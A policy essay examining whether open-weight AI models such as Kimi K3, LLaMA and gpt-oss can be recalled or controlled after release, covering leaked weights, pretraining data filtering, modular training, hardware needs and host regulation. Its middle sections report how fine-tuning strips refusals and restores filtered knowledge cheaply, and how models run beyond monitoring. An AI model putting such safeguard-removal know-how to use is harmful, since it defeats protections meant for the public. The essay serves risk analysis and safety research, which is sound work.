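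The order would fail against private copies, because someone with the weights on a private server can run K3 without Moonshot's permission or a connection to Moonshot. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify and sell the model, and has no clause that lets Moonshot recall it. The licence requires users to obey the law, so a ban might put them in breach. Moonshot would then have a legal claim against them, but it could not identify them or see their copies.

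A group called AtomicBot has made compressed versions of K3, which store each number less precisely so that the model needs less memory. AtomicBot says most people can't run even these, but it made them partly as an archive, so that the files would already exist "the day the hardware or the tooling catches up". Another group, Unsloth, has published its own compressed versions. A website that searches for exact copies of the original files would miss all of these. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which could help a website spot K3 under another name. But these methods require access to the file, so they can't identify copies on private disks.

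A little arithmetic shows why partial success is worth so much less here than it was with CFCs. Suppose that 1,000 people hold copies of a model and that each of them, independently, has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete it. The chance that all of them do is

*0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,*

or about one in 23,000. On average ten copies would survive, and any one of them could supply everybody else again. Destroying 99% of the CFCs left in old refrigerators would prevent about 99% of the damage they would otherwise do. Destroying 99% of the copies of a model might prevent very little, especially as the people who refused to delete theirs would probably include the ones the government was worried about.

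K3 may not have justified such an order. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that a British test found K3's cyber capabilities far behind those of the leading closed models. But the steps would be the same for a more dangerous model, and they would stop working at the same point.

### Two earlier attempts

Meta and Microsoft have both tried to withdraw model weights that were already public. Their models were far smaller than K3, so people could copy them faster and run them on cheaper machines.

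On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users soon uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

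Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (20 March 2023) asked GitHub, the main site for sharing software, to remove a repository named llama-dl, claiming that Meta owned the rights to LLaMA. It said that most of the repository's "forks", the linked copies made by other GitHub users, also infringed those rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

The takedown succeeded on GitHub, where a single letter dealt with 403 repositories, but GitHub had no control over BitTorrent. Eleven weeks later, in a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were still complaining of the model's "unrestrained availability" and asking what Meta had done to limit the damage. They warned that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" after release. The senators were criticising Meta, not testing whether people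 could still get LLaMA, so their letter alone is not strong evidence that it remained available, but their complaint is what one would expect given how BitTorrent works.

Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it offline soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers. They could shut down their own service, but others could still use copies of LLaMA to build another chatbot.

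In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a set of three language models, and deleted it a few hours later. According to Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for offensive or harmful output that Microsoft required before release. Before the deletion, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

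At least one company also kept offering access to WizardLM-2. OctoAI, which hosted models for customers, had put it online almost immediately. After Microsoft deleted the original, OctoAI still invited people to try its copy and ran its own toxicity test. It listed the model, accurately, as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", since the largest WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. That base model would still have been public even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had disappeared.

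Meta had hundreds of pages removed without getting LLaMA back, and WizardLM-2 shows that a developer can have very little time to withdraw a model after release. Neither case shows what a determined government could do, because Meta relied on copyright notices and Microsoft's researchers seem to have wanted a short delay while they finished a test.

### Stolen, hosted and shared weights

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights. Developers can generally withdraw closed models but not open-weight ones, although a closed model's weights don't always stay where the developer put them.

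If someone had stolen Fable 5's weights before 12 June, Anthropic would have obeyed the order in the same way, but the thief would have kept access while everyone else lost it. The stolen model would also have been more dangerous than the one ordinary customers used, because Fable 5 without its classifiers is close to Mythos 5.

In the July letter in favour of open weights, which had 235 signatories by August, companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They are right that secrecy can fail, but this is a poor reason to publish weights if the aim is to keep withdrawal possible, because publication guarantees the loss of control that a breach only might cause. It is a good reason to protect closed weights carefully, since a developer can withdraw a closed model only while its weights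 stay secure. A theft may go unnoticed until someone tries to withdraw the model and finds it still in use.

**Weights at several cloud companies.** Fable 5 ran on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry as well as on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic was still able to withdraw it because it knew who the hosts were and they did what it asked. Each extra host makes withdrawal less reliable, because someone could steal the weights from it and it has to answer to its own government. If a host's government objected to an American order, it might tell the host to keep the model running, and the developer would then depend on whatever technical control it had kept over the host's copy. In June all the major hosts were American, so we can learn little from the case about how such a conflict would end.

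**Weights for vetted researchers.** Meta vetted the researchers who received LLaMA, and Anthropic vetted the partners who used Mythos 5. The two groups may have been equally trustworthy, but Meta sent researchers the weights, while Anthropic let partners use the model without them. Anthropic could therefore cut off every partner on 12 June and let some back in two weeks later. Meta relied on every researcher to keep the files safe, and after one copy reached 4chan, its licence agreements with the others were of little use. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered giving researchers access through a service instead. Some research needs the weights, such as studying the network's internal workings or testing how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards. For that research, the developer has to decide whether the results are worth giving up the ability to withdraw the model.

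### What a takedown can still do

The best counterargument is that governments rarely need to stop everyone. Most laws reduce a harm without eliminating it, and a takedown makes a model harder to get for ordinary people who would otherwise have used it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

The reply is quite persuasive for K3. Few people own machines that can run it, so most users depend on a host. Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models as a service to sign a separate agreement if they and their affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months. Nearly all the cloud companies that resell models exceed that threshold, according to Interconnected, a newsletter on technology policy. The largest hosts would therefore have contracts with Moonshot, and a government would know which companies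 to approach first. Some hosts have prepared for a sudden stop. The American company Databricks, for example, has terms for Moonshot's Kimi models that let it suspend a customer's access immediately. An order to the hosts could probably cut off most K3 users.

How much withdrawing a model would help depends on who is likely to cause the harm. If thousands of people might casually use it to write scam messages or make fake sexual images of classmates, withdrawal would reduce the total harm, because many of them won't bother to find a torrent and rent a server. A few evenings of extra work will hardly deter a criminal group or an intelligence agency that breaks into computer networks. It may also have downloaded the weights on the first day, in case someone tried to withdraw them later.

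The hardware obstacle also shrinks with time. A model that needs a rack of expensive machines in 2026 may need much less in a few years, and AtomicBot made its archive with that in mind. Smaller open-weight models already run on ordinary computers, so their users don't need a host.

Using the power to withdraw models may also weaken that power. After the June suspension, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that customers, particularly in Europe, had begun to doubt whether they should rely on American closed models for anything essential, and that more American companies were talking about open ones. This is a journalist's impression of what businesses were saying, with no figures on how many switched. But a company that has lost a model overnight has a good reason to want one that nobody can take away, and the next order won't affect companies that have moved to open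 weights.

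## What can be fixed in a model before its weights are published

Because nobody can recall a published model, its developer has to do the safety work before release. That work may not last, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can alter the model and run it without the developer (the argument's fourth claim). But some alterations are much harder than others. People routinely remove a model's trained refusals with little effort. Teaching a model something its developer kept out of its training takes more effort, and several research groups are trying to make it much harder.

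### What a download leaves behind

The filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed model depend on the developer's own systems, so they don't come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this can be very valuable, presumably because many businesses want one, but anyone who doesn't can switch it off. Labels that identify AI-made text and images have the same weakness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that users can run a model without the labelling software, and can remove labelling that the developer built into the weights. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself, so it is unlikely to be biased against open-weight models.

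A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. A model acquires most of its abilities in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The developer then trains it, much more briefly, to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes this kind of later training as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

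OpenAI removed the safeguards from its own gpt-oss-120b in a test before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an extra stage of training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model worse at science questions. Outsiders have removed the safeguards too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Only one capable person needs to make such a version, because everyone else can download it.

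Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records might unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Developers have also tried *unlearning*, which means removing the dangerous knowledge itself after pretraining, but the results have been poor. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small update to the weights, can undo the existing methods. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it in pretraining. That leaves pretraining as the place to intervene.

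### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the most direct approach, removing dangerous text from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, aiming for models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for technical terms from a list, which another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that looked dangerous rather than merely biological. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, more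 than 8% of the main collection, so they must have removed a lot of harmless biology too.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test that scored each possible answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

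The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times what the rival safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the rival safeguards but didn't restore any of the missing knowledge in the researchers' models.

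Ten thousand training steps is a small barrier, since O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats a run of that length as enough to reverse the safeguard and estimates its cost at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the bigger obstacle. The documents and questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. That is plausible, but they haven't measured it, and AI models can now do part of the work. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to generate some of their biology training data.

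Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Developers usually publish these models with open weights. The researchers trained versions ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out those proteins made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, although in the largest model most of it came from a single family of viruses.

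Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model this took 12 to 20 hours of work by one H100, a common AI chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the original training needed roughly

*6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (315 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations.*

The recovery needed at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, less than half of one per cent of that.

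Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has more effect on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens, so that an article mentioning a drug in passing would lose only those words. They measured the effect as

*slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.*

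For Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold when they filtered tokens and about 30-fold when they filtered whole documents. These figures measure how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it later. Rathi and Radford claim a tenfold advantage over a leading unlearning method in resisting fine-tuning.

Filtering out only part of the hazardous training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without these cuts, and found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker at biology. This isn't very surprising, since a fact that appeared a thousand times in the data would still appear about five hundred times.

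Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. It can keep specialised facts out of a model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn toxic, probably because being offensive requires no special knowledge. In computer security, Casper and colleagues note that the skills for attack and defence are closely intertwined, so a filter that removed one might well remove the other.

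### Making the knowledge harder to put back

Other researchers try to train models to resist tampering. In *circuit breaking*, one of the better methods, the developer trains the model so that a dangerous topic scrambles its internal processing. A stronger version also disturbs the model's internal signals during training to provoke bad answers and train against them. O'Brien and colleagues found that both methods work well against manipulative prompts but poorly against fine-tuning.

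The researchers also trained a model on false documents about biology, hoping an attacker would have to correct its errors as well as fill its gaps. This failed, and the model's scores on the dangerous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model better at guessing answers to biology questions.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by suppressing a subject during pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data but set some aside. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to train each model on for it to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

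| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering tokens | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

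At the largest model size, the attack took about twenty times as many tokens with suppression as with document filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. But the attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion that Glarou and Jaggi used to train the model.

These totals are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models on particular facts. The ratios between methods are therefore more informative than the totals. Even if the same factor of twenty applied to the $50 attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, it would still cost only $1,000.

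### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering is expensive for a developer that wants a full version of a model for vetted laboratories and a safer one for everybody else, because it has to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get several versions from one training run.

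A method called GRAM gives each layer of the network a large core and several small modules, one for each risky subject. When the training text is general, the program updates the core. When the text is about virology, the program also switches on the virology module and updates it every time, but updates the core only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the virology module before publishing the weights and leave the rest of the model intact.

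The researchers tested GRAM on models with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for private code. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. GRAM could produce the five versions they wanted from one training run instead of five. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

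GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. A developer cannot label trillions of words perfectly, so the researchers left half the training data unlabelled. On the subjects they wanted to exclude, the filtered model then performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM model performed as well as one 60% of the way through. GRAM probably did better because a module already specialised in virology also absorbs much of the virology in unlabelled text.

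There is less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues tested an attacker who fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a bigger attack to recover some of the missing ability. They also don't know what happens when a developer later trains such a model to be a chatbot. Anthropic suggested in July that modular training may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but it had helped produce the research it was commenting on.

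A developer who published the core and kept the deleted module for trusted customers would have to guard that module as carefully as the weights of a closed model. Anyone who stole it could presumably add it to the public model, because switching a module back on restores the missing ability with no further training. The module is also a small file, with about 49 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter model.

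### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. A model at the High level in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

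Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools to remove the model's refusals, train one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and train another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

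OpenAI compared its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. It also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, often by a small margin. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

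The version fine-tuned for hacking barely improved. It scored below o3 on every test that could be run on both, and in simulated computer networks every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High capability level, and the company published the model.

This was a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, since an attacker would remove the refusals. One of its weaknesses was that OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

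Other weaknesses in the testing could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The team used fairly small training sets and simple software tools, and did not try putting back the biology documents that had been filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the real tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that on one biology test the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, so scoring below o3 is not very reassuring. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

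Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. OpenAI stated its own, which makes the limits of its result easier to see. The test provides little evidence of what a government with a much larger budget could do, or what an attacker could do in 2027 with better data and tools.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured risk against a baseline that keeps changing, and did so without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues accept that small increases can add up over many releases, and say developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. But few other developers have followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

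### Giving the model what it lacks

Filtering limits what a model can recall, but it doesn't stop the model from using a document someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the researchers supplied the abstract containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, so the two safeguards complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, no combination of safeguards worked.

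O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. This argument works well for a single fact but less well for a long project that involves finding dozens of papers, combining them and working out why an experiment failed, because a capable model could save a novice years of study. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in their biology version of gpt-oss to removing the refusals and to the web browser, which gpt-oss could already use when OpenAI released it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small and too lightly trained to show what a strong model with a search engine could do.

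Filtering training data is most useful for information that is hard to find elsewhere. A model that can search will probably find a method that is on the open web. But if the method is only in a few restricted reports, or known only to people who have done the work, an attacker must obtain it before supplying it to the model as a document or using it for fine-tuning.

### How long a release decision lasts

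A developer chooses once, at release, which knowledge to include in the public file. Leaving something out can keep the model from providing it for years to people who would never fine-tune a model themselves, until somebody posts a version with that knowledge restored. How soon that happens depends partly on how much the restoration costs.

The $50 estimate is for a small model. Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions imply that a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the same 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on a model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, would cost roughly

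*6 × 10¹² × 3.05 × 10⁸ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $6,100.*

This estimate is rough, because a larger model may need more tokens and spreading the work over many chips takes skill. But even an attack costing a hundred times as much, about $600,000, would fit within the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. It would also cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model.

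A company's decision to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model can also lose its value even if nobody modifies the model. If another company publishes an equally capable model with that knowledge left in, an attacker can use that one instead.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set their warning levels lower than developers of closed models, because they can't add controls later. That seems right, and another reason for caution is that a developer can reverse a decision to hold something back. It can publish a closed model's weights next year. With GRAM, it could in principle publish a model without its virology module now and release the module in five years if vaccines and other defences had improved enough.

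## Whether the hardware needed to run a model can serve as a control point

The argument's fourth claim is that anyone can run a released model if they have suitable hardware. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but the machines that run a large model are expensive, and most users rent them or pay someone else to run the model. A government that can't recall the weights might therefore try to control the machines. That would work best if capable models kept needing a lot of hardware and a few law-abiding companies owned most of it.

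### How much hardware Kimi K3 needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill

*2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,*

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 141 gives 9.9, so the weights need at least ten of these chips. At one byte per weight they would need twenty.

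K3 is close to the lower figure because Moonshot AI released its weights in a four-bit format, which uses half a byte per weight. The company applied this rounding during the later stages of training, which lets a model adapt to the loss of precision. The download is 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than half a byte per weight, because the format also stores scaling factors for small groups of weights and some parts of the network use longer numbers. The extra size raises the minimum to twelve H200s.

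The chips also need working memory for each conversation. An ordinary language model keeps a record of every token it has read or written, which grows with the conversation. K3 does this in only 24 of its 93 layers and keeps a summary of fixed size in the other 69. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, explains that one layer's summary takes about as much memory as the growing record would for a few thousand tokens. Those 69 layers therefore use far less memory in a conversation of a million tokens than they would if they kept the full record. But each additional user still needs working memory, so a busy service needs more chips than a single user does.

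K3 uses about 104 billion weights to process each token, less than 4% of its total. Its layers contain 896 small sub-networks called experts, and for each token a router picks 16 of them to run alongside two that always run. This takes about 27 times less computation than using all the weights. It reduces the memory needed only slightly, because the router may pick different experts for the next token and they all have to be ready.

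A patient user could keep the weights on an ordinary disk and load the experts as the router picks them. At half a byte per weight, the 104 billion weights used for each token take up 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around five seconds. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than a day. Software could speed this up by keeping the most frequently used weights in memory. Someone with only a few questions could therefore still get answers without the chips, but slowly.

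Most people want answers faster than that. Chips usually come in servers of eight, and a published recipe for running Moonshot AI's K3 on Nvidia H200s uses two servers. The vLLM team found that K3 barely fits on one server of eight newer B300s. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, ran it on sixteen B200s and got about 298 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about nine for each. That is slow for a commercial service but usable for a small organisation.

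Sixteen chips cost far more than most households could pay, but a small business could rent them. The costs that Maiwald and colleagues gave for an H100, an older chip, work out at about $4 an hour. Sixteen would cost about $64 an hour, and newer chips cost more. So "anyone can run it" is roughly true of K3 only if renting the chips counts.

Compression reduces the hardware a model needs. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, an unofficial version of Kimi K3, stores the experts at two and a half bits per weight. QuantTrio, which made it, says it runs on a single server with eight H200s, and the model's size and the server's memory are consistent with that claim. Rounding the weights this much can make a model less accurate.

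| Model | Approximate size of the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| K3 at one byte per weight | 2.8 terabytes | at least 20 H200s |
| K3 as released | 1.56 terabytes | at least 12 H200s, in practice 16 |
| K3 at 2.5 bits per weight | 0.9 terabytes | 8 H200s |
| Qwen 3.6 27B at half a byte per weight | 13.5 gigabytes | one gaming card |

### How soon an ordinary computer is enough

The last row of the table lists a model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with 24 gigabytes of memory. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports a speed of 30 to 40 tokens a second on that card, which is faster than most people read. At 35 tokens a second, the card could produce about 3 million tokens a day, enough to write ten thousand short scam emails without a data centre.

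No gaming card can hold K3, but a later, smaller model that fits on one may be able to do what K3 does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It counted models with up to 40 billion weights as fitting on the RTX 5090, the newest card in its comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection has newer figures for open-weight models of any size but none for consumer hardware.

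In the group's data, OpenAI's o1, then one of the best closed models, scored 75% on a test of difficult science questions in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on the same test in July 2025. That month, a small Qwen model overtook o1 on an index that combines several tests.

Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. It may also be longer because a small model has less room for obscure facts. Such a model may match a larger one at mathematics and still contain much less information about an unusual virus. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts slower progress, expecting a model on a single RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, in roughly 18 months. This is one speaker's prediction at an industry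 conference, but the estimate of "a year or less" does depend on what one measures.

Controls on large machines are useful only after a large open-weight model with a dangerous ability is released and before a small one with the same ability arrives. Suppose a closed model first reaches the ability in January, an open-weight model of K3's size reaches it in May, and one that runs on gaming cards reaches it the following January. Until May, the closed model's developer can control access. From May to January, most people who want the ability need a hosting provider or a cluster, and rules for those could stop many of them. After that, the rules would have to cover gaming computers.

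Eight months may be enough to fix vulnerable software or warn hospitals, so the control could still be worth having. But it expires separately for each ability a model has, and a government can't extend it through better enforcement. The government could lower the threshold for its rules from sixteen chips to eight and then to one, but each step would cover more people with innocent reasons to own the hardware.

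### Who runs the large models

During those months, most users of a large open-weight model depend on a company to run it for them. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with big American cloud companies, and that analysts expected the cost to keep most customers from running K3 on their own equipment. According to Willison, most of the seven companies that offered K3 through OpenRouter on release day charged the same $3 per million input tokens. At that price, few people would set up sixteen chips just to save money.

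These companies can see different amounts of what their customers do. Databricks runs Kimi models as part of its own service, so it receives every request and has some chance of enforcing its terms, which forbid customers to use the models to build competing AI systems. CoreWeave also offers a service in which the customer uploads a copy of the weights and CoreWeave runs it. CoreWeave could check the files against a list of banned models, although the customer might have altered them first. With a plain rental, the customer installs whatever they like on the machines. The rental company knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, but it may not know which model is running on them.

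### What governments could require of hosts

The mildest proposal is for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do before opening an account. They would also keep records and refuse people on a government list. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for American cloud companies with foreign customers. It would also require them to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

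Checking the identity of cloud customers works better for controlling training than inference. A cloud company can hardly overlook a training run for a leading model, but running K3 takes only sixteen chips, perhaps for an afternoon, and thousands of harmless customers rent that many. Knowing customers' names would help investigators after an attack and might deter people who want to stay anonymous. However, the company could not tell from a name which rental to worry about, and a criminal could use a shell company or a stolen account.

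Governments could also impose duties on hosts for the models they run. A host can filter requests, watch for abuse, ban customers and stop offering a model that a government has prohibited. These measures would restore much of the protection lost when a model is downloaded, but only for the host's own customers. The host would also have to monitor their traffic, and those who chose an open-weight model for privacy might move to their own machines.

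Legal liability is another way to get hosts to act. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to the European Union's revised law on defective products, which treats software as a product and can make a company pay for harm without proof that it was careless. A business could face claims if it sells a service built on an open-weight model, or if it substantially modifies a model and puts it on the market. This gives commercial hosts a reason to keep safeguards in place. The law exempts people who share free software outside any business, so it doesn't deter a volunteer from removing a model's safeguards and uploading the result for free.

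### How far the law reaches

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the most confident case for controlling access after a model's weights are published. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the United States to ban models that fail a safety assessment, including open-weight ones. Critics say that only law-abiding companies would obey a ban. MacCarthy replies that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. He points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. He also argues that a ban would deter ordinary companies from using dangerous models, just as they are deterred from using anything else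 on the dark web.

He is right about ordinary companies. A bank or a software firm won't build its products on a prohibited model, and a cloud company with government contracts won't host one. The comparison with abuse material is better than the one with guns, because abuse material, like a model, consists of files that people copy. Laws against it haven't removed it from the internet, but they have made it much harder to find by accident and risky to keep.

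The claim that bad actors *have* to use American companies is the weak part of the argument. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities and users abroad, and Moonshot AI's K3 shows how little an American ban would keep from them. A guide to running K3 links to a version on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, that is made for Ascend, the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei. Someone in a third country could therefore get the weights from one Chinese company and run them on another's chips.

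MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China, which would make a banned model slower, more expensive and more awkward to use. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Rules that both countries enforced would cover roughly 90% of that computing power, a larger share than the United States and the European Community had of CFC production. The owners of the remaining 10% could still run a great many copies of K3 and sell access to anyone.

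Privately owned clusters are hard to oversee even inside the United States, because no hosting company checks how they are used. Many companies, universities and government agencies own sixteen suitable chips. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this independence as an attraction of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which a government can run on classified systems with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. A hostile government can do the same, and so can an employee misusing a company's machines. A law can still apply to the owners of these clusters, but enforcing it requires someone to find out what the clusters are being used for.

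Small fine-tuned models are almost entirely beyond the reach of hardware controls. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, beyond any monitoring by a cloud company. Someone could rent a few chips for a day to fine-tune a small model, then run it at home without needing a host again. During that day, the job would look like any other small training run.

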